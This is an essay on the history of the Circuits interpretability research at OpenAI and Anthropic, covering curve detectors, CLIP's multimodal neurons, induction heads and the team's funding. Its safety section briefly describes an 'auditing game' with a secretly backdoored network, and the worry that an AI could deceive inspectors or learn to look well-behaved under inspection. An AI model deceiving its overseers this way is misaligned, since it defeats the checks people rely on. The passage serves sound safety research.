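The other articles took up questions that the work on curves and dogs had left open, including whether the method works only for features that people would have guessed in advance. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons that nobody on the team had expected to find. They respond to fine texture on one side and a smooth or blurred area on the other, such as the tiny feathers on a hummingbird's head in front of a blurred background.

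The team learned how these detectors work by examining the network's weights. In the previous layer, one group of neurons responds to fine texture and another to coarse texture. Each detector has positive weights for the fine-texture group on one side and negative weights for it on the other. Its weights for the coarse-texture group have the opposite signs. Later neurons use the detectors to find the edges of objects. Of the twenty neurons in the next layer most strongly connected to the detectors, eight help to detect boundaries.

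The team had to develop ways of displaying weights before it could study circuits this way. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) describe these methods in *Visualizing Weights*. They write that, as far as they know, nobody before the circuits project had mapped the weights between hidden layers to meaningful algorithms. Their basic method is to put a feature visualization at each end of a grid of weights. To connect neurons two or more layers apart, they multiply the weights along the way.

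Multiplying the weights can give the wrong answer. A boundary detector responds to fine texture on the left and blur on the right, and equally to the reverse. Suppose a neuron for fine texture has a weight of +1 to one intermediate detector and −1 to another, and both have a weight of +1 to the boundary detector. The multiplied weights add up to 1 − 1 = 0, wrongly suggesting that fine texture has no influence. Each intermediate detector replaces negative sums with zero, so the one that responds is not cancelled by the other. Voss and her co-authors found this mistake in their own method and suggested ways around it, but left the details for a future article.

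Two articles dealt with larger structures. InceptionV1 splits most of its layers into branches, which are groups of neurons that work in parallel for a few steps before the network joins their outputs. Voss and colleagues (2021), in *Branch Specialization*, found that all 30 curve-related features in one layer lay in a single branch, which held 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. If the features had fallen into branches at random, the chance of this would have been about:

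(96/480)³⁰ = (1/5)³⁰ ≈ 1 in 10²¹

In the previous layer, all nine detectors that separate black and white from colour were in a branch containing 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. The authors thought that features which share components end up in the same branch because neurons in different branches cannot exchange information until later in the network. In a comment on the article, Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, two neuroscientists at the University of Edinburgh, were struck that specialisation appeared without instructions specific to each branch, whereas many of their colleagues would expect each area of the brain's cortex to need its own developmental mechanism.

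*Weight Banding* (Petrov, Voss and colleagues, 2021) investigated horizontal stripes in the weights of the last layers of several image networks. A newsletter summary, Dynamically Typed's *Distill*, lists InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 among the networks with stripes, but not AlexNet. AlexNet lacks global average pooling, a step near the end of some networks that averages each feature over the whole picture and so discards its location. Petrov and his colleagues suggested that the stripes are a learned way to keep some information about vertical position.

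For these articles, the team studied networks that anyone could download, and it published notebooks so that readers could repeat much of the analysis. It also invited outsiders to join an open Slack group and write for the thread.

### OpenAI Microscope and the neurons of CLIP

In 2020, OpenAI opened Microscope to the public, a website for looking up the neurons of well-known image networks. Visitors could choose a neuron and see its feature visualization beside photographs that activated it. Outsiders could have made these pictures with the group's free software, but the website reduced the work to a few seconds.

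Schubert had built an early version of the tool for the team, and it led to at least one discovery. Voss and her co-authors write that they noticed branch specialisation only because the tool made it easy to browse all the neurons in part of a layer. Browsing was very useful because the field had no agreed list of questions.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) was different because it needed a model that OpenAI had developed itself. The model, CLIP, learned from captioned pictures which words go with which images. OpenAI announced CLIP in January 2021, and the study appeared on 4 March. Outside researchers could not have done the early part of this work because they did not yet have the model. Alec Radford, one of CLIP's creators, co-authored the study.

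Goh led the research and first discovered the neurons. The best-known one responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and a picture of the word "spider". *Neuron Interpretation*, course notes from the university research group Bau Lab, places this neuron in the final layer of one of CLIP's larger versions and compares it with one that neuroscientists found in a human patient in 2005. The human neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry in costume, drawings of her and her written name.

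A neuron in InceptionV1 might respond to a spider's shape, while a single neuron in CLIP can respond to several kinds of picture that share only a subject. The team called such neurons multimodal. Goh told Axios (*Seeing like an AI*, 2021) that most of CLIP's artificial neurons showed evidence of this. The researchers also found neurons for public figures, regions of the world, emotions and religious subjects. Some carried prejudices from the training data, such as a neuron associated with terrorism that also responded to the Middle East.

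The team used the discovery to predict a mistake, much as it had with the baseball and the shark. If the same neurons respond to an object and to its written name, a written name might override the object. The researchers stuck a note reading "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod with near certainty. Others soon pointed out that CLIP could choose only one label in the experiment, and that the effect was much weaker when the captions could describe both the fruit and the note. The result was still useful, but it made CLIP's misunderstanding of the picture look worse than it was.

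The neurons also did not explain everything CLIP could do. CLIP could often recognise a photograph of San Francisco, but the team found no San Francisco neuron, and no simple combination of neurons, such as one for California and one for cities, that explained how. The study extended the program to a modern model, but in less depth. It mostly examined what CLIP's neurons responded to and did not try to rebuild a long circuit from the weights, as the team had done for curves.

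### Doubts about the method

Many machine learning researchers judge a method by its score on a shared test, while others, particularly those who study how people use computers, ask whether it helps its users. The Clarity team offered neither kind of evidence for most of its claims. Olah and colleagues acknowledged a worry in the field that such work was too qualitative to count as science.

The Clarity team argued that a network could be studied the way biologists study an organism. A claim about a circuit can be false, and anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. They also pointed out that the discovery of cells was a qualitative result. Neuroscientists helped improve the team's standards. In 2019, for example, Brian Wandell pressed the team about its use of tuning curves and the importance of whole families of neurons.

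The curve and dog experiments support this answer better than the comparison with cells does, because many qualitative observations have turned out to be wrong. In its work on symmetry, the team trained a new network and forced half of its neurons to have 16 rotated copies. The network's accuracy was "abysmal", but it developed curve, boundary and fur detectors like those in InceptionV1. Olah and his co-authors counted this as a successful prediction, and wrote that qualitative researchers should always worry about fooling themselves. However, the team chose which circuits to publish and ran most of the tests itself, so readers could not tell from its successes how often the method failed.

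The team also found high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a version of ResNet, always between 29 and 33 per cent of the way through the network, so they were not unique to InceptionV1. It then analysed the weights in AlexNet, ResNet and InceptionV3 and found the same combination of fine and coarse texture. This was better evidence than the informal comparisons in *Zoom In*, because it covered the circuit as well as the feature.

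It still concerned a simple visual feature in networks trained on photographs. Olah told the June 2020 conference that some networks trained to play Atari games seemed mostly not to learn meaningful features, and that nobody knew why. *Multimodal Neurons* later showed that a newer, quite different image model had understandable neurons, but did not establish that the same circuits recur.

The amount of labour was harder to defend, because the team spent months on ten curve detectors it had expected to understand in a week. Those ten neurons are a thousandth of InceptionV1, and companies were already training language models with billions of weights. Cammarata and colleagues conceded that it might seem odd to spend so much effort on so few neurons, but said the team had understood the basics of curves at first glance and spent the extra months on details. Some of the techniques it developed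 could be used on other neurons.

This reply is partly right, because a second curve detector takes much less work than the first, and a website can produce thousands of feature visualizations without any human effort. But the group had already made one mistake by relying on a first glance, when it took a fur detector for a detector of dogs' heads. A glance was least useful for polysemantic neurons, and *Visualizing Weights* says that the team did not know how much of the explanation lay in the many small weights that were impractical to inspect. One early reader of *Zoom In* worried that researchers might learn to explain 95 per cent of a network while something dangerous remained in the other 5 per cent.

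In June 2020, Olah suggested two ways to study larger models. Researchers might find groups of circuits that they could understand as single units, as an anatomist can describe a heart without describing every cell. Or they might study only the differences between a new network and one they already understood, instead of starting again each time. Goh had begun work on the second idea but had not published it.

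## What happened when the group divided between OpenAI and Anthropic?

Olah left OpenAI in December 2020 with people from other parts of the company but without most of his own team. Readers of the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* used Twitter posts, second-hand reports and LinkedIn profiles to list who had left. Besides Dario Amodei and Olah, they named Jack Clark, Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Tom Henighan, Ben Mann, Daniela Amodei, Nicholas Joseph and Amanda Askell. The last three had apparently left between December and February.

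A year later, nine of the ten people on the list co-wrote Anthropic's first circuits paper, which has 25 authors and thanks the tenth person on the list, Daniela Amodei, for her support. The thread also mentions Paul Christiano and Jacob Jackson, who left OpenAI at about the same time. Neither co-wrote the paper, and Jackson had started a project of his own.

Two people familiar with the split told the Financial Times in May 2021 that it followed disagreements over OpenAI's direction after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019. Matuschak quotes the report in *Anthropic AI*, a page of his public notes. In a friendlier announcement, OpenAI said that the new project would probably involve less product development and more research. Neither account mentions interpretability or explains why Olah left and his team did not.

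### Who stayed and who left

*Thread*, the opening page of the Circuits thread (Cammarata, Carter and colleagues), lists nine authors. Seven gave OpenAI as their employer. The other two, Ben Egan and Swee Kiat Lim, were at Mount Royal University and Stanford. The best evidence of where the seven were after the split is Goh and colleagues' study of CLIP's neurons, published on 4 March 2021, because its authors updated their affiliations.

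| Circuits author | Affiliation in March 2021 | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Olah | None given | Led Anthropic's first circuits paper |
| Gabriel Goh | OpenAI | Thanked in that paper |
| Nick Cammarata | OpenAI | Thanked in that paper |
| Chelsea Voss | OpenAI | Thanked in that paper; main writer of a Clarity article in April 2021 |
| Michael Petrov | OpenAI | Lead author of a Clarity article in April 2021 |
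| Shan Carter | Observable, a data-visualization company | At Anthropic by April 2024 |
| Ludwig Schubert | None given | Co-author of Clarity articles until April 2021 |

Four of the seven therefore stayed at OpenAI, at least at first. On the day the CLIP study appeared, Axios described Goh as OpenAI's lead researcher on Clarity, so the project still had a leader. Carter left OpenAI but did not go straight to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) lists him as one of the interpretability team's writers but does not give the date he joined. Schubert's blank affiliation suggests that he too had left OpenAI by March 2021, but there is no sign of a new employer.

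Saphra and Wiegreffe write that "researchers involved in the Circuits thread" moved to Anthropic. The plural is misleading for 2021, because Olah is the only one of the thread's nine authors on Anthropic's first circuits paper. That paper credits even people who ran the computers or tested the explanations on themselves, so it probably would have credited a second member of the Clarity team had one joined Anthropic by then.

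The team kept publishing in Distill until spring 2021, with Olah as a co-author. Besides the CLIP study, it published *Visualizing Weights* on 4 February, *Branch Specialization* on 5 April and *Weight Banding* on 8 April. Voss converted a document Olah had written into *Visualizing Weights* and improved its diagrams while he commented, and she wrote *Branch Specialization* from his first version. Petrov wrote the first version of *Weight Banding*, and Olah helped to edit it. The articles do not give dates for the experiments, so we can't tell how much of the research the team did after Olah left and how much it had done earlier.

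Soon afterwards, on 2 July 2021, the journal Distill (2021) announced a hiatus of at least a year because its volunteer editors were burnt out, although existing threads could continue. Olah's new team published on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, and kept Distill's practice of using interactive diagrams and printing comments from other researchers.

### The first interpretability team at Anthropic

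The new team published its first paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021), on 22 December 2021, a year after the departures. The team tried to do for language models what the Circuits thread had done for InceptionV1. Olah led the project, and the paper lists Nelson Elhage, Neel Nanda and Catherine Olsson as its core research contributors.

Elhage had been a software engineer, and his personal site, nelhage, lists Ksplice and the payments company Stripe as earlier employers. Ksplice, which Oracle later bought, made software that updates the Linux kernel while the computer is running, so Elhage already knew the kind of program that Olah compares to neural networks. At Anthropic he built the small models that the paper studies and Garcon, a tool for inspecting the internal activity of models of any size.

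Olsson's previous job is less certain. Matuschak lists her among the OpenAI employees who left to found Anthropic, but the forum thread does not mention her, and she was not an author of any Clarity article. She examined dozens of neurons and attention heads in detail, and she and Elhage built an internal website where colleagues could edit a text and see how the model responded.

The paper gives no earlier employer for Nanda either. He is not on the forum's list of people who left OpenAI, so he was probably a new recruit. He worked out much of how attention heads combine, analysed the small models with Olah, and made the draft easier to follow.

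Three other authors, Henighan, Joseph and Mann, were former OpenAI colleagues of Olah's and did core infrastructure work. But the people who joined him in analyzing the weights were new to the circuits program.

### A transformer as a running sum

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The models in the paper had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. A standard transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information from one position in the text to another, and layers of neurons much like those in an image network. GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two attention layers and no neurons.

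They described such a model as a running sum. At each position the model keeps a list of numbers, which they called the residual stream. It begins as a list that stands for the current token. Each attention layer contains several attention heads working in parallel, and each head calculates something from the stream and adds its result:

final stream = starting list for the token + output of head 1 + output of head 2 + …

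A last matrix, W_U, turns the final stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's score, the more probable the model considers it. Multiplication by a matrix can be applied to each part of a sum separately, so the score also splits into parts:

scores = W_U × (starting list) + W_U × (output of head 1) + W_U × (output of head 2) + …

If the starting list adds 3 to the score for "Obama", one head adds 1 and another subtracts 0.5, the total is 3.5, and a researcher can see where each part came from. In the same way, researchers can measure how strongly two layers are connected, even if there are many layers in between, by multiplying the matrix the earlier layer uses to write to the stream by the matrix the later layer uses to read from it.

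Multiplying weights in this way had sometimes misled the Clarity team, because neurons in InceptionV1 replace negative sums with zero. The residual stream has no such step. Its numbers are rescaled before each layer reads them, but Elhage and colleagues left this out of their equations because most of it can be absorbed into the weights. They had already met the idea of a residual stream in *Branch Specialization*, which in April 2021 described similarly built image networks as parallel branches whose outputs are added together, used the term "residual stream", and predicted that the stream would be unusually polysemantic.

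This prediction points to the main disadvantage. A neuron in InceptionV1 is a natural thing to examine because the network treats each neuron's output separately. This isn't true of the numbers in the residual stream, because somebody could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and get a model that behaves identically with different numbers. The stream is also crowded. In a standard transformer, each layer of neurons typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers. Halfway through a model with 50 such layers, 25 × 4 = 100 times as many neurons have written to the stream as it has numbers. Elhage found signs that some neurons clear space by reading information and writing back its negative.

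### Why a model without attention gives bigram statistics

Take away the attention layers and only the starting list remains:

scores = W_U W_E t

Here t has a 1 for the token that is present and a 0 for every other token, and W_E turns t into the starting list. The formula doesn't include any earlier tokens, so the best such a model can do is learn how often each token follows any given token. These frequencies are called bigram statistics because they concern pairs of neighbouring tokens.

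Suppose "York" follows "New" 60% of the time in the training text and "Zealand" follows it 10% of the time. The ideal scores are the logarithms of these frequencies, log 0.6 = −0.51 and log 0.1 = −2.30. The gap of 1.79 makes "York" e^1.79 = 6 times as probable as "Zealand". The model assigns the same probabilities even when the passage has been about sheep farming and Wellington, because it cannot carry that information to the word "New".

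Every larger transformer also contains this direct path from the current token to the prediction. In these models, the path seems to help predict word pairs that more general grammar rules don't cover, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

### Where a head looks and what it copies

An attention head lets one position use information from another. Textbooks usually describe a head with four matrices. Three calculate a query, a key and a value at every position, and the fourth writes the result into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues multiplied the four matrices in pairs, which gives exactly the same output and leaves two matrices that are easier to interpret.

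The first, W_QK, determines where the head looks. It compares the stream at the present position with the stream at each position up to that point and gives every pair a score. A function called softmax then converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1:

A(i, j) = share of attention that position i gives to position j = softmax over j of (xᵢᵀ W_QK xⱼ)

The second, W_OV, determines what the head copies from wherever it looks:

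output at position i = sum over j of A(i, j) × W_OV xⱼ

A researcher can study the two matrices separately, for example by running the model once to record all the shares of attention, then running it again with those shares held fixed. In the second run, the scores depend linearly on the tokens.

In a model with one attention layer, the QK and OV matrices can each be written as a table whose rows and columns are tokens. The QK table gives the attention score between any two tokens, and the OV table gives the effect of attending to a token on the score of each possible next token. Together they produce rules about three tokens, which the paper calls skip-trigrams. For example, if "keep" occurred earlier and the current token is "in", the score of "mind" increases.

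The split also explains a mistake. Suppose one head has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It gives half its attention to "keep" whether the current token is "in" or "at", and attending to "keep" adds 4 to the scores of both "mind" and "bay".

| Present token | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |
| at | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.5 × 4 = 2 |

(The example comes from the paper, but the numbers are invented.) The head must also raise the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because what it copies from "keep" cannot depend on where it copies to. Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in the tables. They had not measured how much the errors harmed the model's predictions, but they could use the weights to explain a kind of mistake that would look senseless to someone who saw only the model's outputs.

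Most heads in the one-layer models used much of their capacity for copying. If a word had already appeared, they raised its score wherever it might plausibly fit. The team counted these heads using the eigenvalues of the OV table. A positive eigenvalue means, roughly, that some combination of tokens raises its own score. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were copying. The team warned that this is strong evidence but not proof, because a table can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower the scores of some tokens it is supposed to copy.

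How far this amounts to understanding the model is debatable. Each table has 50,000 × 50,000 = 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared themselves to someone who knows how to query a large database. Such a person understands every part of the procedure, but nobody could hold the database's contents in their head.

### An induction head on the sequence A B … A

In a model with two attention layers, a head in the second layer can use the output of a head in the first. In the small models the team studied, this mainly produced induction heads, which Olah discovered. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next.

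In the sequence A B C A, the right guess for the next token is B if the text is repeating itself. At every position, a head in the first layer first copies the previous token into a separate part of the stream. Position 2 then contains both its own token, B, and the token before it, A.

The induction head is in the second layer. At position 4, its query comes from the current token, A. Its keys come from the copied tokens, so it in effect searches for a position whose previous token was A. In this example, a match scores 5 and anything else scores 0.

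| Position | Token | Token copied from one position back | Score against the query "A" | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | 0 | 0.007 |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The share for position 2 is e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3) = 148.4 / 151.4 = 0.98. The OV matrix then copies the token there. If full attention would add 4 to a token's score, B gains 0.98 × 4 = 3.92, while A, which occurs at two of the other positions, gains about 0.05. B's probability relative to A's therefore rises by a factor of about 48.

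A one-layer model cannot do this. Its heads can search only for tokens themselves, so a search for A at position 4 would lead back to position 1, where the only token to copy is A. Such a model can still raise the score of B if B often follows A in ordinary text. An induction head does not depend on how common that pairing is, because it uses what followed A earlier in the same passage.

That difference let the team test the heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary statistics about language are useless on such a text, but the heads still attended to the right places. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the same heads helped predict the later parts of the names Dursley and Potter, each of which is split into several tokens.

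The second test used only the weights. If the explanation is right, an induction head's QK matrix should favour matching tokens and its OV matrix should copy them, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads were extreme on both measures. The team had chosen these heads because they were strongly connected to an earlier head, but that did not guarantee the result. A strong connection could just as well have been negative, and the selection did not require the OV matrices to be positive.

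After publication, the team found a bug in its software that had hidden some of the connections between heads in its main two-layer example. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that looks back over the last several tokens. This made the circuit less tidy than the one in the paper but left the basic mechanism in place. By February 2023, Olah reported that several other researchers had reproduced the general results about induction heads.

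### What carried over from image networks

Olah moved to Anthropic, and the Clarity team's approach to interpreting weights carried over more fully than anything else from its work. The team had interpreted weights in InceptionV1 by visualizing the features that each weight connected. Elhage and colleagues multiplied together the weight matrices of small transformers so that the results linked tokens to tokens, which are readable without visualization. They cited *Visualizing Weights* on this point.

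The Anthropic team also used a similar standard of proof to the Clarity team's. The Clarity team had tested its curve detectors on curves that do not occur in photographs, and the Anthropic team tested induction heads on text that nobody would write. Both teams explained how the weights produce the behaviour, then checked predictions that followed from the explanation. The new paper was more open in one respect, since it linked to the largest entries in several models' tables without selecting the tidy ones. But unlike the Clarity team, which had built curve detectors by hand, the Anthropic team did not write an induction head's weights from scratch and compare it with a trained one, although the recipe is short enough to make this possible.

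Very little of the Clarity team's other work was directly useful. The group no longer studied InceptionV1, so it had little use for the catalogue of neurons that the team had spent years compiling. Feature visualization didn't help with text, because it depends on making small changes to the input, and a word can't be changed slightly in the way a pixel can. To inspect models, the group used Elhage's Garcon in place of Microscope and Lucid, which had served that purpose at OpenAI. Olah wrote a new library, PySvelte, for interactive diagrams.

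When the group moved to language, it also entered a field that already had many researchers. Saphra and Wiegreffe date close studies of linguistic structure inside neural networks to 2016 at the latest, and the specialists had held their own workshop since 2018. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that most of their mathematical observations were not new and that others had already derived the same way of splitting a transformer into paths. They thought their contribution was to use the mathematics for reverse engineering. Saphra and Wiegreffe criticize how little the newcomers engaged with earlier research, but they accept that the work on induction heads went beyond it, because previous studies had described heads one at a time and this one explained how two of them work together.

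The group had relied on understandable neurons in InceptionV1, but the Anthropic team found neurons in language models much harder to explain. The exceptions were some neurons about 5 per cent of the way through a model, which often respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. The difficulty was the main reason for building models without neurons, an omission that Elhage and colleagues called a major weakness. The omitted layers hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's weights, and many attention heads interact with them, so the methods in the paper could explain well under a third of such a model.

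The team suspected superposition. Other researchers later published strong evidence that typical neurons in language models are polysemantic. Olah wrote in 2023 that he and his colleagues were "relieved to see that we weren't the only ones finding this".

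## What did the companies supply, and why?

Many kinds of employer could have provided the salaries, engineers and computers the group needed for its work on InceptionV1. By 2021 the group wanted to study models that only a few companies could build.

### Time and engineers

The Clarity team spent months on ten curve detectors and published the results in a journal that Olah had helped to found. At a company, the team only had to satisfy its managers, but this would have been a risky way to start a university career. Hubinger (2019) explained in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* that universities hired and promoted machine learning researchers mainly for conference papers, and that conferences mostly judged papers by whether they set a new record on a shared test.

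Permanent professors also have that kind of time, and so did researchers at OpenAI, which was still a charity when Olah joined. Companies also varied in how much freedom they gave. Olah told 80,000 Hours in 2021 that Anthropic wanted a single research agenda, which the staff worked out together, instead of "lots of people doing their own thing". Interpretability was part of that agenda, but a researcher there probably had less freedom to pursue a personal interest than Olah did at Google.

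Engineers were harder to find outside the companies. The Clarity team had written most of the software for InceptionV1 itself, but much ordinary software fails on very large models. Even researchers with access to one need specialists to build tools for it, and few engineers had experience with models of this size because few places had trained them. Anthropic had 17 employees at the time of the interview. Its most urgent vacancies, according to Olah, were for an engineer to keep its computing cluster running, another to spread large models efficiently across the cluster, and a security expert. Researchers were looking after the cluster themselves, and he thought each hour of a specialist's work would save them more than an hour.

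Anthropic also wanted a specialist in data visualization. Olah compared good visual tools to the glassware that made early chemistry experiments possible. But visualization work did not require a company, since Katherine Ye of Carnegie Mellon University had built early prototypes for the group's 2018 article.

### Computing power and unreleased models

InceptionV1 needed so little computing power that the group could give readers notebooks that ran in a web browser. Anthropic's cluster, by contrast, cost tens of millions of dollars a year. Olah guessed that many academic labs had only a couple of GPUs, the chips researchers use to train networks. He thought AI was becoming more like particle physics, where research groups share machines that none could afford alone.

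However, Anthropic's first circuits paper mostly analysed models with one or two attention layers, which a university could probably have trained. Amodei wrote in 2025 that people could study many parts of interpretability without huge computing resources. The cluster mattered more for testing whether mechanisms found in small models also exist in large ones.

Only a company could give the group early access to a new model. Olah said the study of CLIP's neurons would have been impossible without a state-of-the-art model and close contact with the people building it.

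Olah estimated that safety researchers who depended on other people's models worked one to three years behind. At a company that trained large models but kept its safety researchers apart from the training team, the delay might be a year or even six months. University labs were further behind. A year's delay hardly matters to somebody studying how image networks recognise curves, but it matters a great deal to somebody trying to find a dangerous fault in a model before its release.

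But a company can give researchers access without employing them. In the same interview, Olah suggested that a few organisations might train models and many other people might study them, although he thought it was still unclear how to share them safely. Hubinger reports that in 2019 Olah was already recommending interpretability to researchers who could not afford to train large models. Outsiders lacked access partly because the companies chose to keep their models private.

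### What would a five-person team have cost?

OpenAI's tax filings allow a rough estimate of the Clarity team's budget, which does not seem to be public. ProPublica's *Openai Inc* lists $286,073 in pay to Olah from the nonprofit in 2019, $133,485 from related organisations and $11,284 in other compensation, a total of $430,842. It does not list his colleagues on the team. Four other members of OpenAI's technical staff received between about $160,000 and $311,000 each in 2020, though some may have worked for only part of the year.

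The tax rate and office costs in the estimate come from OpenAI's 2018 filing, which Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* reproduces.

| Item | Assumption | Estimated cost for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Team leader | Olah's total compensation in 2019 | $431,000 |
| Four colleagues | $300,000 each | $1,200,000 |
| Payroll taxes | 7.4 per cent of pay, as at OpenAI in 2018 | $121,000 |
| Rent, legal fees, travel and other office costs | $50,000 per person, slightly above OpenAI's 2018 average of $47,000 | $250,000 |
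| Computing | A guess for work on small public networks | $100,000 |
| Total | | $2,102,000 |

The estimate is therefore about $2.1 million a year. It falls to $1.7 million if the four colleagues cost $200,000 each, and rises to $2.7 million if they each cost as much as Olah. It excludes the cost of training models and any shares in the company, which OpenAI began to offer in 2019. OpenAI had trained CLIP for other reasons, so the Clarity team could study it without paying to train it.

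By this estimate, the team would have cost about 4 per cent of the $51.5 million that OpenAI spent in 2018. More than four-fifths of the team's cost would have been for people, while the share of OpenAI's overall budget spent on people was falling. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI experts’ salaries are topping $1 million*, pay and benefits took over $7 million of the $11 million that OpenAI spent in its first year. By 2018 they took only 30 per cent of its spending, and computing probably took much of the rest. Even at $20 million a year, Anthropic's cluster would have cost nearly ten times as much as the team.

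A team like this was a small expense for an AI company, though a large one for most other employers, so the company could fund it without being sure that the research would work.

### How was circuits research supposed to make AI safer?

Google's managers supported Olah but left little record of why they thought his research was worth paying for. OpenAI divided its work into capabilities, safety and policy, and interpretability clearly belonged under safety. Hubinger's summary is the most detailed account from those years of the safety argument for interpretability. He wrote it after long exchanges with Olah but warned that it was his own interpretation.

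Olah's main hope was that researchers could inspect a network before anyone used it, and start again if they found that it had learned something dangerous. The Clarity team practised with an "auditing game". One researcher secretly altered a network, for example so that it labelled pictures containing both a dog and a cat as rifles. Another then had to find the change using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. The game is a better test than a search for interesting neurons because it has a known right answer, but it is easier than the real problem because the altered network does nothing to hide the change. Hubinger noted that inspection might fail if an AI system was trying to deceive the people inspecting it.

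Olah also hoped that understanding networks would change how engineers build them. Someone who has only seen bridges made by piling up wood may not worry about a bigger pile, but would worry after watching an engineer calculate the loads on a bridge. Similarly, researchers who usually understood part of each network might be more alarmed by what they did not understand. Interpretability could also help with training, because people could correct a network's reasoning as well as its answers. The danger is that training might teach the network to appear well-behaved when inspected with these tools while it did something else.

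Olah's least likely hope was for what he called microscope AI. People would train a network on a large collection of data, work out what it had learned and use that knowledge themselves, so the network would never need to act in the world. He conceded that companies would probably get more out of systems that act.

All of this depended on the method working for much more capable networks. Olah expected networks to become easier to understand as they improved, up to roughly human ability, because he thought weak networks lack the capacity to form clear concepts. He had found InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. The neurons that Anthropic found hard to explain in language models did not fit this trend. This does not refute Olah's theory, since language models differ from image networks in many ways. But the method had become harder to use on the models that worried him most.

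### Olah's case for working on the largest models

By 2021 Olah was arguing that safety researchers should work inside an organisation that built very large models. He thought companies would keep building such models whatever Anthropic did, and that these models had faults smaller ones did not. Some of the largest language models gave wrong answers to questions they could demonstrably answer correctly. Researchers could not study this problem in a model that could barely write a coherent sentence.

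As models grew, their overall error fell smoothly, but their skill at a particular task, such as arithmetic, could jump suddenly. Olah suspected that a circuit changed abruptly at that point, and he wanted to look for the change in the weights. To do this, a researcher needs models both smaller and larger than the size at which the skill jumps.

The obvious objection is that another company building large models might make everyone else build them faster. Olah took this seriously, and was most worried about a race in which companies neglected safety. He replied with some rough arithmetic. Suppose an ordinary lab spends 5 per cent of its effort on safety and Anthropic spends 50 per cent. If safety research is 20 times as useful when it uses the newest models, then for the same total effort Anthropic achieves:

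(50 × 20) / (5 × 1) = 200 times as much

Without the factor of 20, the advantage is only tenfold. Olah said his belief in this factor mattered most to him, but the numbers were suppositions. His best evidence from interpretability was the CLIP study, and one success can't show how much access helps in general. The small models in Anthropic's first circuits paper suggest the factor varied a lot from project to project.

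He also argued that if large models turned out to be too dangerous to build, governments would need strong evidence before stopping anyone from building them, and that researchers could get this evidence only from large models. He thought it would be a serious failure to lose the help that safe AI might give with problems like global poverty.

Amodei's 2025 account agrees with most of this. He writes that Anthropic's founders made mechanistic interpretability central to the company, and argues that people cannot reliably predict or rule out deception in a system whose workings they do not understand. He wrote this four years later, as the head of a company that was still hiring interpretability researchers. But when Anthropic announced its first funding round in May 2021, it already listed tools for making large models more interpretable among its main research aims (Anthropic, 2021). The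 announcement supports his claim to have backed the work early, though it is weaker evidence of his reasons.

### Recruitment, reputation and products

Critics have suggested that AI companies had less noble reasons to pay for safety research. For example, it may have helped them hire. Good researchers were scarce, and OpenAI paid Ilya Sutskever, its research director, $1.9 million in 2016 while it was still a nonprofit. Olah said that exceptional engineers were more likely to join Anthropic if they cared about its mission. He was describing the appeal of safety in general, so we can't tell how many people joined because of interpretability.

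The evidence that the work helped Anthropic's reputation is better. In its 2021 funding announcement, Anthropic listed "Circuit-Based Interpretability" and "Multimodal Neurons" among the team's earlier achievements, next to the language model GPT-3. The research helped show investors and possible recruits that the new company was competent. Anthropic could benefit in this way and still believe entirely in the research.

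Stephen Casper (2024) went further in *EIS XIII*, where he began to wonder whether Anthropic's research was better explained as "safety washing" than as practical safety work. He was reviewing a new Anthropic paper on sparse autoencoders, a method for separating the features that a network mixes together. He had published ten predictions about the paper beforehand and judged that it fulfilled three. Anthropic had found features relevant to safety, but had not shown that the method was better than existing ones at finding and removing a harmful behaviour. Casper also criticised the publicity around the paper.

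One commenter replied that it was important to know whether the method worked on large models, and that independent researchers could run some of the missing tests but not that one. Casper's complaint about comparisons is a good reason to doubt the practical value of the results. It is weaker evidence about motives, because researchers who sincerely care about safety can also choose flattering examples. His evidence also dates from 2024, well after the circuits program.

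Anthropic expected to make money from safety research. Olah said in 2021 that models were becoming capable enough to be useful, and that customers' inability to trust them was starting to limit their value. Amodei wrote more bluntly in 2025 that Anthropic would try to use interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", particularly in industries where customers need explanations for decisions. The law requires such explanations for mortgage assessments, for instance.

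This motive is much less convincing for the Clarity team. OpenAI said in 2019 that it was concentrating on new technology rather than commercial products. Fortune (2019) reported in July that Microsoft would become OpenAI's preferred partner for commercialising that technology. But a catalogue of neurons in an old Google network was not much use to either company, and the team gave its methods away. If OpenAI benefited, it was probably through its reputation or knowledge it hoped to use later.

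### Where did the salaries come from?

Google paid for the earliest work with money from its ordinary business. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* quotes OpenAI's 2016 application for charitable status, which described its goal as helping humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Donations made up 99.9 per cent of OpenAI's revenue in 2018, the year Olah joined.

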